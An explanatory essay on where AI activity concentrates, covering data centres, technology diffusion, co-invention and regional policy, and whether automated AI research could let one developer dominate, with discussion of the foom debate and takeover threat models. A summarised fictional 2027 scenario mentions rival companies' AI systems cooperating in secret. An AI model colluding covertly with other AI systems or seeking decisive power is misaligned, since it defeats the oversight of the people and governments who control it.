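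Tax revenue and even a few year-round jobs from a data centre can matter in a farming town with seasonal work, but residents may also pay more for electricity. On the grid that serves 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states, annual power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, or about $125 for each person served.

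A region can also have many AI users and little AI computing of its own, as Europe does.

### How slowly technology jobs leave home

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) measured how fast earlier technologies spread. They took new phrases from influential American patents, used Wikipedia to identify those that named technologies, and searched for them in job advertisements. This gave them 1,286 technologies, including smartphones and machine learning, and 51 million advertisements from 2010 to 2019.

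Silicon Valley accounted for 28.7% of the pioneering locations for the most commercially important technologies, and the cities between Boston and Washington for 27.6%. To see whether the jobs stayed there, the researchers gave each city a score for each technology:

city's share of the technology's jobs / city's share of all jobs

A city's score is its share of a technology's jobs divided by its share of all jobs, so a city with 2% of all jobs and 6% of smartphone jobs scores 3. If every city scored 1, the technology would have spread completely. Concentration, measured by the variation in these scores, fell by about 18.5% in the first ten years. At that rate, complete dispersal would take 54 years. A different calculation for the most important technologies gives 82 years. Both estimates extend a straight line well beyond the data.

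Pioneering cities started with scores about 1.08 higher than they would otherwise have had, and the advantage shrank by 0.032 a year. A city that would normally have 5% of a technology's jobs would therefore start with about 10.4%, have 8.8% after ten years, and lose its advantage after 34 years. The advantage lasted an estimated 45 years for jobs in highly educated occupations and 31 for those in less educated ones.

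The kind of work explains much of the difference. Jobs using a technology spread about two and a half times as fast as jobs in its research, development and production. Software sorted the job advertisements into these two groups, and people who checked its work found it was right only about two-thirds of the time. Such mistakes usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the real gap may be larger.

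If AI follows this pattern and we date its emergence to ChatGPT's release in 2022, the Bay Area would keep an advantage in highly skilled AI jobs until the late 2060s. That date is very uncertain, partly because machine learning is much older than ChatGPT. The spread of AI skills beyond the leading areas in 2026 suggests that AI use could disperse faster than before. Venture funding and office leases give less reason to expect AI development to disperse faster too.

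### The work of adapting a technology

Greenstein calls the work of adapting a new technology to particular uses "co-invention." This work often happens inside a company's ordinary operations, so official research statistics don't include it.

Some co-invention is incremental, meaning that a business adds the new technology to what it already does. Greenstein's Digitopoly post *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025) describes how over 2,000 American radio stations went online. Those with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013, and no station used the internet to overtake the rest of the industry. Incremental co-invention happens wherever businesses already exist.

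Novel co-invention creates a new kind of service, as Netflix did with streaming. Most attempts fail, but *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) found that novel co-invention creates the most value. Among some 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps from 2013, incremental projects accounted for only about 6% of the value. Even if all the value missing from the data came from small incremental projects, the incremental share would be below 18%.

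The leading centres of novel co-invention were the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Los Angeles. The Bay Area and Seattle had the technical skill, while New York and Los Angeles had people who understood media and entertainment. Success usually required both kinds of knowledge. This gives cities without a leading AI developer a way to take part, but also suggests that just installing chatbots in local offices won't create a major new industry.

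### Finance, medicine and manufacturing

The most visible early hiring of AI specialists is in finance. Financial firms employ 20% of AI specialists in each of New York and Dallas, 19% in Toronto and 16% in Chicago. That is about 13,600 people in New York and 6,000 in Dallas. New York's tech workforce overtook the Bay Area's between 2022 and 2025, reaching 394,300 compared with 375,730 (Estrada, 2026, *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco*). Across the United States and Canada, finance, insurance and real estate gained 90,530 tech jobs after 2022, while the tech industry lost 21,262.

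These gains may not all bring more jobs in finance. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, expects to hire more AI specialists but fewer bankers in some categories. When a bank builds its own AI tools, the city gains skilled workers but not necessarily independent suppliers. Some of those workers may later leave to start firms that sell to other banks.

Greenstein thinks medical start-ups do much better with a doctor on the team. His example is a student who trains a neural network on 10,000 dental X-rays. The network might find 90% of cavities and still have almost no commercial value. A useful product has to work with dentists' equipment and insurers' procedures, receive reliable updates and find much more than cavities. Dentists might welcome such a product, because they dislike reading X-rays and don't charge for doing so.

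A city with large hospitals has people who understand such details, and patient records that distant developers may lack. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* cites research showing that medical AI models have relied heavily on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. A hospital elsewhere could help a local firm build a model that works better for its own patients. If it gives its records to an outside developer instead, it may lose this advantage, much like the managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café chain.

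The gains from manufacturing can spread across several places. U.S. Steel, for example, worked with Google on a maintenance system that drew on knowledge from its Minnesota ore operations. The first phase covered 60 haul trucks and might cut repair time by 20%. Minnesota gets the faster repairs, Google in California gets paid for its technology, and any extra profit goes to U.S. Steel, which is based in Pittsburgh. An independent supplier in Minnesota could keep more of the income there if it learned to adapt the system and sold that skill to other mines.

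Health care and most of manufacturing created hardly any of the value that Greenstein and his co-authors found in novel co-invention. Websites and apps may have been less useful for surgery or steelmaking than for entertainment. AI can read scans and plan repairs, so it can help with more of these industries' central work. But the regulation and old equipment that slowed earlier technologies remain.

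### Whether governments should spread AI activity

The economic case against spreading AI activity is that clusters make people more productive. Kalyani and colleagues cite research by Enrico Moretti, who found that inventors produced more after moving to larger clusters. If a cluster makes each researcher 10% more productive, a programme that moves 1,000 of them elsewhere loses output equal to the work of 100. The benefits to the new places would have to outweigh this loss.

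Muro and colleagues argue that spreading AI work beyond the current hubs would have benefits. At present, talented people elsewhere may never get to work on AI, developers may overlook uses in farming or logistics, and successful hubs become expensive places to live. These are good reasons to suspect that the market concentrates AI too much, but Brookings' maps don't measure the harm and would look the same whether clustering was wasteful or efficient.

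Muro and colleagues cite Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's finding that American research spending during the space race earned social returns above 20% and permanently changed where high-tech industry was located. But this was a huge national programme, so smaller regional grants may do much less. *The Geography of Innovative Firms* (Chikis, Kleinman and Prato, 2025) uses a model estimated from patents, citations and the locations of research sites. It finds that companies expand into too few places, and that policies to encourage wider expansion would bring larger gains than ordinary research subsidies. This supports helping an established company open a second laboratory elsewhere more than trying to create a new Silicon Valley from nothing.

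In testimony to the US Senate in March, Muro (2026) said that the Bay Area and the star hubs, 30 areas in all, accounted for about 60% of the country's research and development flows. He proposed new centres devoted to AI in particular industries and regions. However, research was no more concentrated than hiring, since the same 30 areas had two-thirds of AI job advertisements.

The case for public spending is strongest for co-invention. A $65 million federal grant supports AI training and adoption in Georgia's manufacturing industry, and an AI research institute in Iowa works on farming. Muro observes in Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025) that AI activity often grows around universities, some of which match their research to regional industries. Such programmes build on knowledge a region already has, and local firms can rent or download an AI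 model. Governments should still compare the results with those in similar regions that got no money, since Georgia's factories would have adopted some AI anyway.

Tax breaks for data centres are harder to defend. Virginia's sales-tax exemption alone cost about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Brookings found that incentives equalled only about 2% of construction spending in counties where the large cloud and AI companies build centres for themselves, and that these companies chose locations based on power, land and internet connections. Incentives reached 62% of construction spending for centres whose owners rent space to other companies, and those centres brought fewer kinds of local jobs.

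Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* that shortages of large sites and grid connections have given local governments more bargaining power. A county could offer faster permits in exchange for research partnerships with local firms or computing time for a nearby university.

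## Whether automated AI research would end the dispersion

Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed models by two to six months. A gap that short matters little to most businesses while AI improves at a steady pace. But if a developer's models help it build better models, and those speed up the next round of research, a lead of a few months could put it far ahead of everyone else.

### What a lead is worth

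If capability doubles every D months, a developer that leads by L months is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table gives the value of a three-month lead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
| 7 months | 1.35 times |
| 4 months | 1.68 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. By that measure, a three-month lead now means a larger gap in capability than it used to.

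The formula treats capability as a single number, but a developer can lead in programming and trail in robotics. Doubling a score also doesn't necessarily double its value, since a customer whose jobs all take an hour may gain nothing from an agent that can work for sixteen hours.

The formula also assumes that the lag stays the same when progress speeds up. The next table starts with capability doubling every six months and the leader three months ahead. The last column shows how long the follower would need, a year later, to reach the leader's level at that point.

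| Change of pace | Leader's advantage after a year | Time needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer speeds up | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| Both double their pace at once | 1.4 times | 6 weeks |
| The follower doubles its pace three months after the leader | 2 times | 3 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 5.7 times | 15 months |

If automated AI research speeds up the leader and its followers together, capability spreads faster than before. If it speeds up only the leader, the leader soon has little competition. The outcome therefore depends on how soon followers get whatever made the leader faster.

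### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated this in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their exchange. Yudkowsky expected a sudden take-off, or "foom", in which one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Hanson also expected AI to help improve AI, but thought the gains would spread through the whole economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the way gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with different people making each step.

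Much of their disagreement was about how lumpy innovation is, meaning how far progress comes from a few big advances rather than many small ones. Suppose a developer makes 100 small advances in an average year, each worth 1% of the year's progress, and they arrive at random. The number in a given year typically differs from 100 by about 10, so a lucky year puts the developer about five weeks ahead. If it instead averages one big advance a year, a lucky year with two can put it a whole year ahead.

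Hanson thinks most progress comes from small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he points to the best locomotives since about 1800, whose biggest improvements made up only a small part of the total. He also notes that the most cited research papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. This pattern is much the same in every field, so he sees no reason to expect AI to be unusual. But citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its contribution. Small advances can also produce a sudden result, as they did with the first nuclear bomb, where no single improvement caused an explosion by itself.

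Yudkowsky's best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and quickly surpassed earlier programs. Hanson replied that a single big jump, like a single big earthquake, is little evidence of how often big ones happen, and that two in a row would have impressed him more.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looks like another big jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the jump may have come from an unusually large model, in which case progress might later slow again. Five months after Mythos Preview's release, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack programs. A large advance can therefore give its developer an important but temporary lead.

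Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether developers would share their improvements. Hanson told AI Impacts that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, a developer that improves one tool gains by selling it and buying others from its rivals, and a developer that refuses to trade has to make every tool itself. Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects with different designs could exchange improvements easily. Trade is easier today than he expected, because developers use similar network designs and can rent one another's models. However, most leading developers forbid distillation.

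Hanson also compared AI with three earlier accelerations in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their closest relatives. Farmers displaced many hunter-gatherers, but some of their neighbours took up farming. Britain industrialised first, and other countries copied its machines within decades. He concluded that first movers gained a smaller advantage each time, as it became easier to copy them. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the early industrial countries still used their lead to conquer much of the world.

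In 2019 Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. But progress could be faster than he expected and still be shared, as he predicted.

### Lasting dominance without a sudden jump

The industrial empires are central to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepts that AI progress may be gradual and widely shared, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still puts the chance that one project could gain the power to take over the world at 30% or more.

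He argues that at several points in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thinks Germany's army of 1939 would have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years should be enough.

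Kokotajlo argues that the leading developer doesn't need to discover more than the rest of the world combined, in response to the common objection that none can. In his model, developers can use every published idea as well as their own secret ones, so the developer with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more. He expected spies and leaks to reveal secrets only a little faster than they do today, and investors to support a leading company for years without demanding a profit.

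The other developers might respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard to organise, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another dominant project. That objection may be a good one if the worry is world conquest, but a coalition of 20 developers would still leave AI with many owners.

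Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If AI lets the rival gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

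He compares two developers that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. The formula 2^(L/D) describes this case. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks quickly.

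After the correction, Kokotajlo still thinks a company that does 30% of the important research at the start could probably achieve dominance. One reader suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas, not the lead in time, and Kokotajlo accepted that this could be right. Another pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. Whether automated research would end the dispersion then depends largely on how much AI progress happens inside the leading companies and stays there.

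### AI research inside the companies

Drexler describes AI improving AI through many separate services, which wouldn't need a single owner. But the clearest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research now comes from inside one company.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then examined how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work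 ran without people.

These hundreds of kinds of task look like Drexler's division of labour, but one company controls all of it.

The 26% figure measures who does the work, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast it goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied its internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth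 in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, since experiments still need compute. It interprets an earlier Anthropic estimate as implying that they would have to work about 40 times as fast.

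Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared its choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Its choices matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. She adds that if each acceleration causes another, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But doubling the pace is only one step, and the extrapolation assumes that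 later steps will be just as easy.

### Has the leader pulled away?

METR's evidence doesn't show that Anthropic is improving faster than its rivals. Scores on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

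Several developers can also speed up together without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Several leading developers adopted both.

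The lag of open-weight models didn't clearly grow in 2026 either. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, compared with 71 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But at a pace 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, 64 days bring as much progress as 90 to 122 days did before. The best open-weight model was therefore probably further behind in capability, even though its lag in days was slightly shorter. This resembles the third row of the earlier table, in which the follower speeds up a few months after the leader.

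### What would keep improvements in-house

A company can slow its followers by withholding its best models, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that OpenAI was briefing officials on Astra, a stronger model than the GPT-5.6 it had released in July. If a developer's private model is three months ahead of its public one, and a rival is two months behind the public one, the true gap is five months. With capability doubling every four months, the private model is 2.4 times as capable as the rival's, while the public model is only 1.4 times as capable.

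A developer that withholds its models loses revenue. Anthropic was earning $30 billion a year in early 2026, so six months without sales would have cost it about $15 billion. A developer can avoid most of that loss by selling its previous model and keeping only the newest for research. It would still have to stay ahead of competitors that sell their best models, which may be hard if they are only two months behind.

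Anthropic is already keeping research methods secret. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy makes sense if Anthropic thinks rivals could use its methods soon after learning of them.

People still take some of this knowledge with them when they change companies. Axios reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people may understand all of it, and agents can't leave for a competitor. However, anyone who stole the weights of the model running those agents would gain the equivalent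 of a whole research staff.

Shared suppliers make it harder for one developer to keep a lead. When Nvidia makes faster chips, every customer that can buy them benefits. A company like Discovery Loop could also sell automated research to many developers, which would let them all speed up. But Discovery Loop plans to improve its own AI designs first, and it depends on Google for computing power.

### Chips and real-world tests

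Limits on compute slow a leader down but don't necessarily help small firms. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, AI handles all of its own improvement and only compute limits the pace. If every developer had equally good automated researchers, those with the most chips could run the most experiments. Advanced AI might then have five or six owners, but not hundreds. A leader could also lose its advantage to a richer rival, since a company with three times as many chips can match one whose software gets three times as much from each chip.

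Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that AI could speed up its own development by helping to design better chips and produce more of them, as well as by improving software. A company can improve its software on its own, but better chips depend on designers, toolmakers and factories in several countries. These firms would expect a share of the gains and could sell to more than one AI developer. An acceleration that needed better chips would therefore probably be shared among more firms than one that needed only better software.

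Many services also need tests that AI can't speed up. A model that recognises olive-tree diseases needs testing over a growing season, and a new drug needs trials. During the tests, competitors can learn from public results, and local firms can use records that the leading developer lacks. Programming and mathematics have few such delays because software can check an answer immediately. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks of this kind. One developer might therefore dominate programming while farming and medicine still have many suppliers.

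### How far a lead could grow

If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a small early advantage can become very large. Suppose an economy of size 1 grows 10% a year, one of size 2 grows 20%, and so on. One country starts at 1.2 and another at 1.0, and they share nothing.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 times |
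| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 times |

The follower is always 20 months behind the leader. The leader's size would become infinite a few months after year 8, so some physical limit must stop the process before then.

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examines whether growth of this kind could give one country more than 99% of world output. He also considers trade, the spread of technology and resources in space. A leader that sells AI abroad also speeds up its customers' growth, but if it refused to sell, it would keep its technology to itself and lose the income.

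The process might also end before the gap became that large. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance of more than ten years of AI progress in one year at about 20%. In their model, extra researchers working in parallel add less and less, and software eventually approaches a limit. A follower three months behind would reach that limit three months after the leader, unless the leader stopped it. The danger would be greatest during those three months, when the leader might use its advantage to buy up chips, take over rivals or influence governments.

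Ownership could also become more concentrated even if several developers build superhuman AI at nearly the same time. In one published scenario for 2027, three American companies start about a month apart. Even if capability doubled every month, the leader would be only twice as capable as the others. Two of the companies then merge because they fear falling behind. The leader's model turns out to be dangerous, and a Chinese company that has stolen it pulls ahead, so the US government makes the leader sell most of its compute to the merged company. The AI systems of rival companies also cooperate in secret. The scenario is fictional, but mergers and government orders could realistically end a competitive market without any developer winning the research race.

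### Signs to watch for

| What to measure | If leads are compounding | If capability is still spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models | It grows in days while progress speeds up | It shrinks roughly in line with faster progress |
| Gap between private and public models | Developers use their best models for many months before selling them | They sell new models within weeks |
| Changes of leader | One developer keeps the best model through several releases | The lead keeps changing hands |
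| Pace of research at different developers | Only the most automated developer speeds up | Others speed up within a few months |
| Market for research tools | Developers keep automated researchers for themselves | Independent firms sell them to many developers |
| Ownership of compute | One developer's share rises quickly | New developers can still get enough chips |

The lag in days is the easiest to track, but it misses private models and changes in the pace of progress. The pace of research at several developers would be more informative, but so far outsiders have been able to examine it closely only at Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations. If OpenAI, Google and Moonshot allowed the same measurements, the evaluators could see whether a speed-up at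 one company reached the others within months.
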